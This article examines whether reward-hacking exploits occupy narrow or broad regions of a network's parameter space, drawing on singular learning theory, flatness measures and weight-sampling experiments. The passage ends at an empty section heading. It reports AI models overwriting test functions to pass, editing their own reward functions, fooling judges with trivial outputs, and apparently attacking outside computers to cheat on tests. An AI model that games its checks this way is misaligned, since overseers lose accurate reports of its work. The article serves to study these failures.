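# Whether high-reward exploits occupy narrow or broad regions of parameter space

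## The question and the two views

Reward hacking is when an AI system earns a high score in training without doing the task its designers intended. For example, in *Steering RL Training*, a set of experiments on a small language model called Qwen3-4B, researchers gave the model programming problems and checked each answer with a function named run_tests(), which held the test cases. They also left a loophole that let the model replace this function by defining its own run_tests() in its answer. In training, the model learned to write a replacement that its program would pass, whether or not the program was correct. Researchers disagree about how readily training finds behaviours like this, and especially about whether it finds the most extreme ones. Part of the disagreement is about how much of parameter space, the set of all possible settings of a network's internal numbers, these behaviours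 occupy.

Those numbers are the network's weights, and Qwen3-4B has about four billion of them. Every possible setting of the weights is a point in parameter space, so one trained model is one point. A language model's weights determine its policy, which assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

Reinforcement learning moves the point by repeatedly adjusting the weights. At each step, the training program samples attempts at tasks, called rollouts, and scores them. From these it estimates the gradient, which is the direction of the small change in the weights that would raise the expected score fastest. It then adjusts the weights in that direction to make better-scoring responses more probable. A run consists of hundreds or thousands of these steps. The order of the tasks and the sampling of responses are both random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices,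 and researchers repeat a run with other seeds to find out whether a result was luck. The score is a proxy reward, meaning that it stands in for what the designers want, which they usually cannot write down in a form a computer can check.

An exploit is a behaviour that earns high proxy reward without doing the intended task, and reward hacking is learning or using one. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that whether a behaviour counts also depends on the training. A flattering answer is an exploit if the reward function rewarded flattery against the designers' wishes, and otherwise it is just a bad answer. Developers often train chat models against a preference model, a second network that predicts which answers people will like. If that network scores agreement more highly than the developers intended, the chat model learns sycophancy, which means telling users what they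 want to hear. Many writers also call reward hacking "specification gaming", especially when a system meets the literal terms of its score but not their purpose. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes a classic case in which a simulated boat circles to collect power-ups and never completes its race.

Extreme exploits are far from anything the designers foresaw. For example, the system might take over the process that computes its score, or find an output that scores far above any honest one. The distinction between ordinary and extreme exploits is not sharp. Overwriting run_tests() interferes with the scoring, but test tampering is now familiar enough to count as an ordinary exploit, like flattery.

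### Edge instantiation

The theoretical case for expecting extreme exploits is older than today's language models. *Edge instantiation*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, states that for most objectives people might write down, the highest-scoring outcome lies at an extreme edge of the possible outcomes. That outcome looks like a bizarre instance of what they asked for, or not like an instance of it at all.

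Bill Hibbard, an early writer on the problem, suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, which they would learn from pictures of smiling people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that such AIs would tile the reachable universe with molecular smiley faces. If more smiles score higher, the best outcome contains as many as will fit, and the most will fit when each is as small as possible. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, has made the general point that maximising some features of an outcome tends to drive unconstrained features, in this case the size of a smile, to extreme values.

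Obvious fixes have the same problem. Suppose an agent has to fill a cauldron, and the designers try to stop it from flooding the building by giving it a score of 1 for at least four buckets of water and 0 for less. Even though the score can't exceed 1, the agent still has a reason to do more than necessary. If it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it can raise its expected score by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron, which makes it 99.99% sure.

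All of this concerns the maximum, which nobody computes when training a network. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the term "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" for the belief that training yields a model that satisfies its training objective, and argues that approximation, estimation and optimisation errors always prevent this. A reinforcement learning run starts from one particular point, usually a model already trained on a great deal of text, then moves in small steps and learns only from the rollouts it samples. A universe of tiny smiles might score highest and still never influence an update, because no rollout ever produced it.

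The argument still has some force. Where a higher-scoring policy is within reach of gradient training, the higher score is a real reason to expect training to move towards it. The Arbital article also points out that a single stage of strong optimisation anywhere in an agent's thinking is enough to pick out an extreme plan, and this still applies when training makes only small updates. A trained model that compares many plans and takes the best-scoring one can arrive at an extreme outcome even if its weights are in an unremarkable region of parameter space. That outcome would come from the model's own search while it runs, so knowing the geometry of parameter space would do little to help predict it.

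An absurd outcome need not come from a narrow region of parameter space. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with other language models as judges, and one judge accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer on 63% of problems. Always printing a brace is about as simple as a policy can be, so presumably a great many weight settings produce it.

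### Who expects what

One view holds that exploits must be easy to reach because they recur across training runs. Successful cheating raises the score, and training strengthens whatever raised the score, which Rogero calls almost a tautology. NIST, the US standards agency, describes reward hacking as models "converging on unintended solutions that provide a high reward". *Steering RL Training* reports hacking in every run the researchers observed with the loophole open and no countermeasure in place. On this view, an exploit that appears under seed after seed is unlikely to occupy a tiny region that training hits by luck. But hacking doesn't appear this reliably in every experiment. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, across many variants of reinforcement learning on coding tasks, models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompts told them to look for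 hacks.

The opposing view is that the most extreme exploits are isolated points that training misses. Its best-known advocate is the alignment researcher Alex Turner, though Turner writes about what gets reinforced and seldom about geometry. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The update strengthens the computations that were running at the time, which dealt with rubbish and bins. It doesn't strengthen any computation about the button, because none was running. Theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms reach the reward-maximising policy, but only if the learner keeps trying every action, and a real machine that did so would soon destroy itself. Turner therefore expects training to settle early on the pursuit of something correlated with reward, such as tidy rooms, well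 before it could reach the pursuit of reward itself.

Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to that essay, similarly holds that realistic agents do not simply seek to maximise the output of their reward function. Pope doubts that Hibbard's scheme would work, but also rejects the prediction that training an AI on smiles would lead it to make molecular smiley faces.

Yudkowsky is Turner's usual opponent here, though they disagree less than their tone suggests. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that a powerful AI strongly optimising a reward signal would kill its operators, since deceiving or replacing the people who hand out reward is one way to get more of it. Turner, replying on the website TurnTrout, takes this as a sign that Yudkowsky thinks a trained agent maximises reward. But in the same list, Yudkowsky denies that training hard on an exact loss function (the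 quantity training minimises) gives the AI that function as its goal. Yudkowsky asserts that lethal high-scoring options exist in the world whatever the optimiser, and that a sufficiently powerful system aimed at the signal would take them. That claim would hold even if gradient training never found such an option by itself.

In a later post on TurnTrout, Turner grants that specification gaming is common in frontier models but separates it from reward tampering, in which a system alters the reward mechanism. The main evidence on tampering is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude by stages towards editing its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. The experiment tested one model on one sequence of tasks, and it bears only on tampering. Rogero's survey includes a far more drastic case from July 2026, in which OpenAI models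 attacked outside companies' computers, apparently to cheat on tests. Still, the two views could both be right about their own examples if the exploits that recur are things like hard-coded test answers and the ones that training does not find are things like seizing the reward computation.

The two views would conflict if ordinary exploits led to extreme ones. Suppose that learning to fake test results moves the weights to a point where the model starts to attempt tampering. Tampering would then be only a few steps beyond a common exploit, however rare it looked at the start. Turner has moved somewhat in this direction. Language models have already learned about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward could already be present, and the updates could strengthen them. Since 2022, Turner has come to think the direct pursuit of reward is more likely, but still predicts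 that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

Others are less sure. On the forum copy of *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, one commenter thought it would be really difficult for a model to stumble on overwriting its reward in a serious training pipeline, while another thought it quite natural, citing people who become addicted to drugs. A third doubted that the line between gaming and tampering is a natural one, citing a model that overwrote the timer when told to make a program fast. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the essayist Gwern disagrees more strongly with Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

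### What "narrow" can mean

Someone who calls an exploit narrow may mean that it occupies a small volume of parameter space, that it has a small basin of attraction, or that training is unlikely to sample it. An exploit can be narrow in one of these senses but not another, and much of the dispute depends on which sense is meant.

The volume of a behaviour is the share of parameter space whose weights produce it. Measuring that share requires a probability distribution over weights, for example the one used to set a network's starting weights. The volume of an exploit is then the probability that weights drawn from that distribution would produce it without any training. A single solution is flat if its reward stays high under small changes to the weights, and sharp if it doesn't. Flat solutions have more volume immediately around them, and the local learning coefficient measures how fast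 that volume shrinks as the required performance gets closer to perfect. Flatness at one point doesn't determine the total volume, since a behaviour could consist of a huge number of scattered sharp solutions.

The basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a given training procedure ends at the behaviour. It can be large even when the volume is tiny. The fraction of random weights that produce fluent English is too small to hit by chance, yet training routinely reaches such weights. A tiny volume alone therefore doesn't show that training will miss an exploit. Conversely, a large region of exploits may never matter if it is far from the pretrained model where training starts. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began hacking under reinforcement learning only after it had been fine-tuned on data that included demonstrations of hacking, and its hacking rate then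 peaked at about 96%. The fine-tuning changed the starting point but not the volume of hacking weights. Likewise, an exploit that recurs across many seeds from one pretrained model is evidence about the region near that model, but only weak evidence about volume.

The chance that training samples the exploit depends on its base rate, the fraction of rollouts that show it before reinforcement learning begins, and on the number of rollouts in the run. A toy case shows that this chance can be small even when the basin covers all of parameter space. Suppose a policy has a single weight θ and chooses the exploit with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), earning reward 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is p and its gradient is p(1 − p), which is always positive, so following the exact gradient leads to the exploit from every starting point. But p grows at the rate p²(1 − p)², so the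 climb takes roughly one over the base rate. With a base rate of one in a billion, a run of 10,000 rollouts has about one chance in 100,000 of containing the exploit even once. If the run doesn't contain it, every reward is zero and the weight does not change.

Lyu and colleagues found much the same in real models. They defined an exploit's exposure as the expected number of rewarded instances per training step, which is the number of rollouts times the rate at which the policy produces the exploit times the rate at which the judge accepts it. Their unaltered policy produced exploits 5 times in 76,800 rollouts against a judge known to be vulnerable, and hacking never became common. When they fine-tuned the policy to produce the exploits more often, hacking became common in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, and the number of steps this took was almost exactly inversely proportional to exposure.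 An extreme exploit may therefore be absent from training only because no rollout contained it, and that could change if the model begins to try such exploits, even if the reward stays the same.

Frequent sampling is not sufficient either. An exposure of about two rewarded instances per step was enough for an exploit to take hold on hard problems in one of these runs, but exploits on easy problems failed to take hold at exposures as high as 9.4. The training method, GRPO, scores each rollout against others for the same prompt. On an easy problem, most of the others earn the reward by solving the problem, so the exploit gains little by comparison. *SimHack* (2026) used a different approach and reached a compatible result, finding that when hacking began depended on the training recipe and chance as well as the model's initial tendency to hack.

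## What theory predicts about the size of a region

Mathematics can settle part of the dispute about volume. Existing formulas give the volume of the region around a single solution and describe how an idealised learner trades that volume off against reward. Both sets of formulas rest on assumptions, some of which fit exploits poorly.

### The volume around one solution

Suppose that at a setting of the weights, w*, the policy earns at least as much expected proxy reward as at any nearby setting. A policy's regret is how far its expected proxy reward falls short of the best that any setting can achieve, so w* is a local minimum of the regret. For a given tolerance ε, V(ε) is the volume of the set of nearby settings whose regret is within ε of the regret at w*. A larger V(ε) means a broader solution.

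Close to w*, a quadratic function usually approximates the regret well. The slope at a minimum is zero, so what matters is the curvature. The Hessian, H, is the table of second derivatives that records it, with one row and one column for each of the d weights. Moving a distance x along one of the Hessian's principal directions, where the curvature is h, raises the regret by about hx²/2. The increase stays below ε as long as x is less than √(2ε/h). The acceptable settings therefore fill an ellipsoid with d axes, and each axis has a half-length of √(2ε/h) for its own value of h. Multiplying the half-lengths together gives the volume, up to a constant. The product of all the curvatures is the determinant of the Hessian, so

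V(ε) ≈ C · ε^(d/2) / √(det H),

where C depends only on the number of weights. For two solutions in the same network, C and ε cancel, and the ratio of their volumes depends only on the two determinants.

With many weights, small differences in curvature produce enormous differences in volume. Suppose an exploit tolerates half as large a perturbation as the intended solution in 1,000 of Qwen3-4B's four billion directions, and an equally large one in the rest. Each halved axis halves the volume, so the exploit has 2^−1000 of the intended solution's volume, or about 1 part in 10^301. If the exploit were instead just 1% less tolerant in all four billion directions, its volume would be smaller by a factor with more than 17 million digits. By this standard, an exploit with a billionth of the intended solution's volume would be about as broad as the intended solution, since halving the tolerance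 in only 30 directions produces that ratio.

Real regions are not ellipsoids. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) uses a formula that works for any region containing the straight line from w* to each of its points. If r(u) is the distance from w* to the edge of the region in direction u, the volume is proportional to the average of r(u)^d over all directions. With d in the millions, the few directions in which the region extends farthest dominate the average, and a random sample almost never includes them. An estimate from randomly sampled directions is therefore likely to be millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose improve it by sampling flatter directions more often.

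The volume can also be infinite if the curvature in some direction is exactly zero and stays zero, because the region never ends in that direction. Scherlis and Belrose tested a digit classifier on images that never used several of the pixels, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value. They avoid infinite volumes by measuring volume as a probability under the distribution used to choose a network's starting weights.

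### Rescaling the weights

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a deeper objection to measuring flatness by curvature. They studied networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Doubling the input to such a unit doubles its output, so multiplying all the weights in one layer by a positive number α and dividing those in the next layer by α leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But the curvature along the first layer's weights falls by a factor of α², and the curvature along the second layer's rises by the same factor. Choosing α suitably can therefore make almost any minimum as sharp as one likes without changing the network's behaviour.

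For example, a network with two positive weights, a and b, outputs b·max(0, ax) for an input x. Training should make it output 1 when x is 1, so its loss is (ab − 1)². The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 both have zero loss and give identical outputs for every input, but the largest curvature of the loss is 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second. The zero-loss settings form the infinitely long curve ab = 1, and the settings with loss below a given tolerance form a strip along it with infinite area. Dinh and colleagues proved that the connected low-loss region around any minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer has infinite volume, provided neither layer's weights are all zero. All these minima are therefore equally flat if flatness is measured by that volume.

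The effect also appears in practice. In one experiment from *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), rescaling a network's weights during training made its measured sharpness spike. The network soon returned to almost the same function, and the probability of getting that function from random weights returned to almost its earlier value. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that both sharp and flat models can generalise perfectly on synthetic tasks.

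If an exploit's weights are sharper than an honest model's, that alone doesn't show that the exploit is narrow, because the difference might only reflect how training scaled the layers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives a connection between how flat a policy's optimum is and how accurate the proxy reward is there, which would suggest that flat regions contain fewer exploits. A fair test of that idea needs a measure that rescaling can't change, or a comparison between models whose weights have a common scale.

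The local learning coefficient (LLC) is such a measure. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) describes how fast V(ε) shrinks instead of how large it is. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) behaves like c·ε^λ, sometimes multiplied by a power of log(1/ε), and the exponent λ is the LLC. Halving a small ε divides the volume by about 2^λ. If the regret curves upwards in every direction, the quadratic formula applies and λ is d/2. Flat directions lower λ. In the network with two weights, the width of the strip is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2 at both settings, although one looks 50 times sharper than the other.

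Rescaling the parameters can't change λ. Near a given solution, any smooth and reversible change of coordinates multiplies volumes by a factor that stays between two fixed positive numbers, so it can change c but not the exponent λ. Lau and colleagues prove this and point out that V(ε) itself can change at any fixed tolerance. They also rescaled two layers of a small ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude. The estimated LLC stayed the same, though they had to adjust the sampling method by hand to match each rescaling.

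LLC estimates also show that the quadratic approximation is poor. Lau and colleagues trained a network with about 1.9 million weights to read handwritten digits and estimated its LLC at around 1,000, whereas the quadratic formula would give about 930,000. So as the tolerance tightens, the region around a real solution shrinks far more slowly than an ellipsoid would.

But the LLC ignores c, which can be important. The exploit with half the tolerance in 1,000 directions has the same LLC as the intended solution, even though its volume is 2^−1000 times as large. For this sort of reason, Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume itself at ordinary tolerances, since they want to compare networks that may have little in common.

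The LLC also doesn't measure complexity in the everyday sense. Lau and colleagues construct a model with a single weight, w, that outputs w^8 times the identity function plus (1 − w^8) times a random lookup table. The identity function (w = 1) is far easier to describe than the table (w = 0), but its LLC is 1/2 and the table's is 1/16, because the output hardly changes when w moves slightly away from zero. They admit that the example feels contrived, but it means that an exploit that is easy to describe won't necessarily have a low LLC.

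### The free energy formula

The volume of a region directly affects how much probability a Bayesian learner assigns to it. The learner starts with a probability distribution over all settings of the weights, called the prior. After seeing n examples, it multiplies the probability of each setting by e^(−nL), where L is that setting's average loss on the examples, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

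To find the probability of a whole region, add up the contributions of all the settings in it. If the lowest loss in the region is L*, most of the total comes from settings whose loss is within about 1/n of L*, because the exponential makes the others negligible. The volume of those settings is V(1/n), which is roughly c·n^(−λ). The region's total is therefore about e^(−nL*) · n^(−λ), leaving out the constant. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives the region's free energy:

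F ≈ n·L* + λ·log n.

The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Sumio Watanabe proved a precise version of this formula as part of singular learning theory, which deals with models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights give the same function. As the amount of data increases, the first term grows much faster than the second, so the region with the better fit always becomes more probable eventually. With less data, a broader region with a worse fit can be more probable.

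*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to reinforcement learning. Regret, G, replaces loss, and n becomes the number of trajectories, which are complete attempts at the task. Because the trajectories come from policies the learner used earlier, Elliott and colleagues weight each one by how much more or less likely the policy being evaluated is to produce it than the policy that did. The free energy is about nG + λ·log n. A solution with lower regret but a higher LLC than another becomes the more probable of the two once n/log n exceeds the difference in LLC divided by the difference in regret.

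The theorem assumes that no possible trajectory earns more than the optimal return from the same starting point. This holds, for example, if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. At a local minimum that isn't the best solution overall, the formula also requires a condition on the variance of the regret estimates, which must be checked case by case. An honest policy that scores a little less than an exploit is such a minimum, so the formula applies to it only if that condition holds.

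Elliott and colleagues tested the theory in a simple game in which a mouse looks for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The mouse earns more reward the sooner it reaches the cheese. In the main runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random square in the rest. They trained a network with 15 convolutional layers using REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, and repeated the run with 25 seeds.

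Training moved through three stages, with sudden drops in regret between them. At first the mouse went up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Next it headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. The average estimated LLC rose from 28.4 in the first stage to 126.2 in the second and 328.7 in the third. Late in the third stage the LLC gradually fell while the policy barely changed, so training seems to have moved towards broader versions of the same behaviour.

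The formula also fits what happened when the researchers reduced the penalty for arriving late. The mouse stayed in the first stage longer, and with the lowest penalty some sets of runs skipped the second stage. A lower penalty makes the better policy's advantage smaller, so under the formula it takes more data for that policy to win.

This game had no exploit, since the highest-scoring policy was also the one the designers would want. Elliott and colleagues use their theory to warn that a simple but misaligned policy could keep training from reaching an optimal and safe one. If the reward is faulty, however, the optimal policy is the exploit. The same bias toward simplicity would then keep training at the honest policy for a while, if the honest policy is the simpler of the two.

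### Where gradient training differs

A Bayesian learner weighs every region of parameter space at once, whereas gradient training follows a single path. Nobody has worked out exactly how the two are related. Elliott and colleagues call this an open challenge, and use the theory only to make qualitative predictions that they can test.

Scherlis and Belrose discuss a strong hypothesis that training samples weights from the Bayesian distribution, but they think it is probably false for real networks. In principle, it would hold for a method that adds suitable random noise to every gradient step, but only after an unrealistically long run. They prefer a weaker version, in which the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the prior probability of the larger neighbourhood that contains it. The relevant volume is then closer to that of the basin of attraction.

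Other research suggests that the two kinds of learning are related, at least in supervised learning, where the network learns from correct answers. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models the late part of training as diffusion through a porous material. Under its assumptions, the weights settle into a modified Bayesian distribution, concentrated in the areas that training can reach. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compares gradient training with random sampling of weights that fit the training data. In small image classifiers with up to 600 training images, gradient training's advantage on new images generally shrank as the number of training images grew. This is some reason to think that volume matters more when there is more data, but these experiments are very different from a language model learning an exploit.

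Reinforcement learning on a language model adds two further problems. First, the free energy formula describes the limit of many trajectories, where even very rare ones appear. A real run may end before a rare exploit has appeared once, as in the toy case with a base rate of one in a billion. Second, the prior contributes only a constant to the formula, which stops mattering as n grows. But a language model's initial weights already encode a great deal about which responses are likely, and the run may be too short to outweigh them.

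### A worked example

Suppose the intended solution has a proxy regret of 0.1 and an LLC of 10, and an exploit has a regret of 0 and an LLC of 50. The exploit scores better but is narrower. Its free energy is lower than the intended solution's when 0.1n is greater than 40·log n, which happens above about n = 3,230. If the exploit's LLC were 5, it would also be broader than the intended solution, and its free energy would be lower at every n above 1.

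| Trajectories (n) | Free energy of intended solution | Free energy of exploit with LLC 50 | Free energy of exploit with LLC 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56 | 230 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 169 | 345 | 35 |
| 3,230 | 404 | 404 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 1,092 | 461 | 46 |

Probabilities depend exponentially on free energy, so the change from one solution to the other is abrupt. After 1,000 trajectories, the odds favour the intended solution over the narrower exploit by more than 10^76 to 1, but after 10,000 they favour the exploit by an even larger ratio. A Bayesian learner that looked completely safe from this exploit after 1,000 trajectories could therefore adopt it later without any change in the reward.

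The figure of 3,230 depends on the scale of the rewards and on constants that the formula leaves out, so it isn't a forecast for a real run. Doubling every reward would lower it to about 1,460. The omitted constants can matter as much as the LLC. With the original rewards, if the exploit's region were smaller by the constant factor of 2^−1000 from the earlier example, its free energy would rise by 693 and the threshold would rise to about 10,600.

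The size of the reward matters more for extreme exploits. The ratio n/log n is never less than about 2.72, so an exploit whose advantage in reward is greater than 40/2.72, or about 15, wins at every n above 1 despite being much narrower. When rewards have no upper limit, an output that scores far above any honest one could easily have such an advantage. A narrow region therefore gives a Bayesian learner little protection against an extreme exploit with a large enough score. Gradient training might still miss the exploit, but only because it never samples that output.

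Pass/fail rewards remove this possibility. If a response earns 1 for passing and 0 for failing, an honest solution already earns the maximum, so an exploit gains nothing on tasks the model can solve honestly. The intended solution's regret is then at most the fraction of tasks it fails, so the 0.1 in the example could stand for a model that fails one task in ten. If it failed one in a hundred, the exploit with an LLC of 50 would win only above about n = 42,600. If it failed none, that exploit would never win, and the exploit with an LLC of 5 would still win, but only because it is broader.

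Whether a pass/fail reward favours an exploit therefore depends on how hard the tasks are for the model. Lyu and colleagues also saw exploits take hold on hard problems but not on easy ones, though in their case the cause was GRPO's comparison of rollouts.

The exploit also has to pass reliably. One judge accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, so a model that always prints it has a regret of at least 0.37, which is worse than an honest policy that fails one task in ten. A model could do better by solving the problems it can and printing the brace only when it is stuck. But it would need both the skill to solve problems and a way to recognise failure, and that combination presumably occupies a narrower region than either behaviour alone.

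Even with a limit on the reward, the agent with the cauldron had a reason to build helpers, but they added only 0.0009 to its expected score. If building them raised the LLC by 40, a Bayesian learner would do so only above about 590,000 trajectories. With limited data, the learner may not adopt a small improvement near the maximum if it occupies a much smaller volume of parameter space.

### Rare outputs and common weights

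An exploit doesn't necessarily occupy a tiny region just because its output is unusual. Suppose a judge has a flaw that makes it accept one particular string of 20 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible strings of that length, and a policy that picked tokens evenly at random would practically never print the accepted one. But the number of other possible strings doesn't determine how many weight settings print this one reliably.

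Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved that a function can occupy a much larger share of a very simple network's parameter space than its share of all possible functions. The network is a perceptron, which takes several inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if their weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. With seven inputs there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and only one of them always outputs 0. This function resembles an exploit in that it gives one answer to everything. A perceptron computes it whenever all seven weights are negative, whatever their sizes. If the weights are drawn from any distribution that makes every combination of signs equally likely, this happens with probability 1/128, compared with 1/2^128 if random weights produced all functions equally often.

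Their theorem also covers the other functions. With seven inputs there are 128 possible input patterns, and the number for which a random perceptron outputs 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 127. Each of these counts therefore has probability 1/128. Only one function outputs 1 for none of the patterns, but a great many output 1 for exactly half, so the 1/128 for that count is divided among them. On average, a function that almost always gives the same answer is thus much more probable than one that gives both answers about equally often. Mingard and colleagues also proved that, in very wide networks, adding ReLU layers strengthens this bias.

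The same point applies to arguments that count possible behaviours. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* criticises the argument that, because there are more possible schemers (AIs that hide their real goals from people) than non-schemers, training might well produce a schemer. Such counts give no probabilities unless we know how many settings of the weights produce each kind of AI. Similarly, we can't dismiss an exploit just because it is one behaviour among very many.

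Constant answers can fool real graders. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that a policy they were training collapsed into printing stock phrases such as "Solution". *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports top-ranked scores for a model that gives the same irrelevant response to every instruction. A rough estimate suggests that such policies need not constrain many weights. Choosing one string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 332 bits. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per weight, so the string would take up the capacity of around 90 weights. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per weight, which would raise the figure to around 170. Both figures are a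 negligible fraction of the weights in a model with four billion.

This calculation leaves out what it takes to ignore the prompt. Ignoring it may not require precise weights, since a model keeps printing the string as long as each correct token stays much more likely than the alternatives, and many weights could change without affecting this. The mouse experiment gives some support for this, because the policy with the lowest LLC ignored where the cheese was. But a pretrained language model responds to its prompt in many ways, and overriding them all might take a large, coordinated change to the weights. The region of fixed-string policies could therefore be broad but far from where training starts.

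How broad a region is also depends on the distribution used to measure it. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) drew 100 million random parameter settings for a network with seven inputs. With small random weights, simple functions appeared far more often than they would if every function were equally likely. With weights eight times as large, the networks were strongly biased towards complex functions. For the same network and reward, an exploit could therefore be common under one distribution and rare under another.

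Taking over the scoring process is a harder case than printing a fixed string, because a policy has to find and interpret the scoring code, then alter it without breaking anything. Very few random weight settings could do this, but very few could write a correct program either, so the intended solution also occupies a tiny region by this measure. In a pretrained model that can already program, the two policies would use mostly the same abilities. Turning one into the other might then take little extra information, and if so, this exploit would be far less isolated than its volume among random weights suggests.

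## Sampling weights at random

The most direct way to measure the volume of parameter space an exploit occupies would be to draw weights at random and count how many of the resulting models show the exploit. If the weights are drawn from the distribution used to initialise the network, this works only for tiny networks, because no feasible number of draws would yield a larger model that is competent, let alone one that uses the exploit. Researchers have instead measured how far a trained network's weights can move before its behaviour changes, and sampled weights close to those of a pretrained model, where competent models are common.

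### Measuring outwards from a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose estimate the chance that weights drawn from the starting distribution would land in the region around a given trained network where behaviour is almost identical to that network's. They measure differences in behaviour by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities two models assign to the same outcomes, and average it over a set of inputs. Their usual tolerance is 0.01 nats, which means the original model gives the outcomes it predicts about 1% more probability, on average, than a copy with altered weights does.

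The method picks a random direction in parameter space and uses a binary search to find how far the weights can move that way before the divergence reaches 0.01 nats. It repeats this for between 100 and 3,000 directions and converts the distances into a volume. To avoid missing the few widest directions, Scherlis and Belrose bias the sampling towards weights that the model seems to tolerate changing. Adam, a popular training algorithm, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradients, and a small average suggests that the weight can move further without harm. Dividing each result by a correction factor compensates for the bias.

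The chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^m is at most 1 in 10^m. Scherlis and Belrose therefore treat their estimates as lower bounds, and when two versions of the method disagree, they trust the larger estimate.

For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, they estimate a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000. That is about 39 bits of information per weight, more than ten times the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues estimated a GPT-style model can store. The two quantities aren't quite the same, but the gap suggests the true volume is much larger than the estimate.

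Scherlis and Belrose also tested an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, adding a term to its training loss that encouraged it to do poorly on a separate "poison" set of images while still fitting its ordinary training images. By the end of training, the poisoned network had a smaller volume than a normally trained classifier, even when they measured behaviour only on the ordinary training images, where the two networks' performance was indistinguishable. But the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of the run, and fell below the other only after about 30,000 steps.

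The poisoned classifier's narrowness may not carry over to every exploit. The classifier had to learn the ordinary task and an exception to it, which presumably takes more information than the task alone. A model that hacks only when it can't solve a problem also has to learn both, but one that always prints a lone brace doesn't. EleutherAI has tested local volume as a way to detect misaligned models, partly on the idea that anomalous behaviour may degrade faster when noise disturbs the weights.

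The intended solution could instead be narrower than the exploit. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained classifiers on different amounts of data, then measured the volume around each one using only the loss on a small dataset. Like Scherlis and Belrose, they found that poisoned networks had smaller volumes. But networks trained on more correct data also had smaller volumes than those trained on the small dataset alone, even though they did far better on new images. Fan and colleagues suggest that training on little data misses these better solutions because their volumes are so small. Extra data adds requirements, each of which rules out some weights. Similarly, an exploit only has to earn a high reward, while an intended solution also has to meet requirements that the reward doesn't measure.

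This method would be hard to use for comparing an exploit directly with an honest policy, because its individual samples differ by thousands or millions of orders of magnitude. An exploit with 2^−1000 of the intended solution's volume, as in the earlier example, is smaller by only about 300 orders of magnitude, so sampling noise could easily hide the difference. The method also measures the region around only one network, so it misses any separate regions that produce the same exploit.

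Pakman and colleagues estimated how many weight settings across a whole parameter space produce each combination of training and test accuracy within chosen ranges, though only for networks with up to about 150,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. Their program moves through parameter space by flipping a few weights at a time. Each visit to a combination adds a penalty that makes a return less likely, so the program samples rare combinations as well as common ones. These penalties are then used to estimate how many settings produce each combination. If proxy reward and true performance replaced the two accuracies, the same method could count how many high-scoring settings are exploits. Nobody appears to have done this, even for a toy task.

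Such a count still wouldn't show exactly where training ends up. Scherlis and Belrose show that the odds of training ending in one region rather than another equal the ratio of the regions' volumes times the ratio of how densely training runs end in them. Volume methods measure only the first ratio. How much the second matters seems to depend on the network. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) studied matrix factorisation, a simplified stand-in for a neural network. They proved that guessing weights at random until some fit the data generalises worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper.

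### Task experts near a pretrained model

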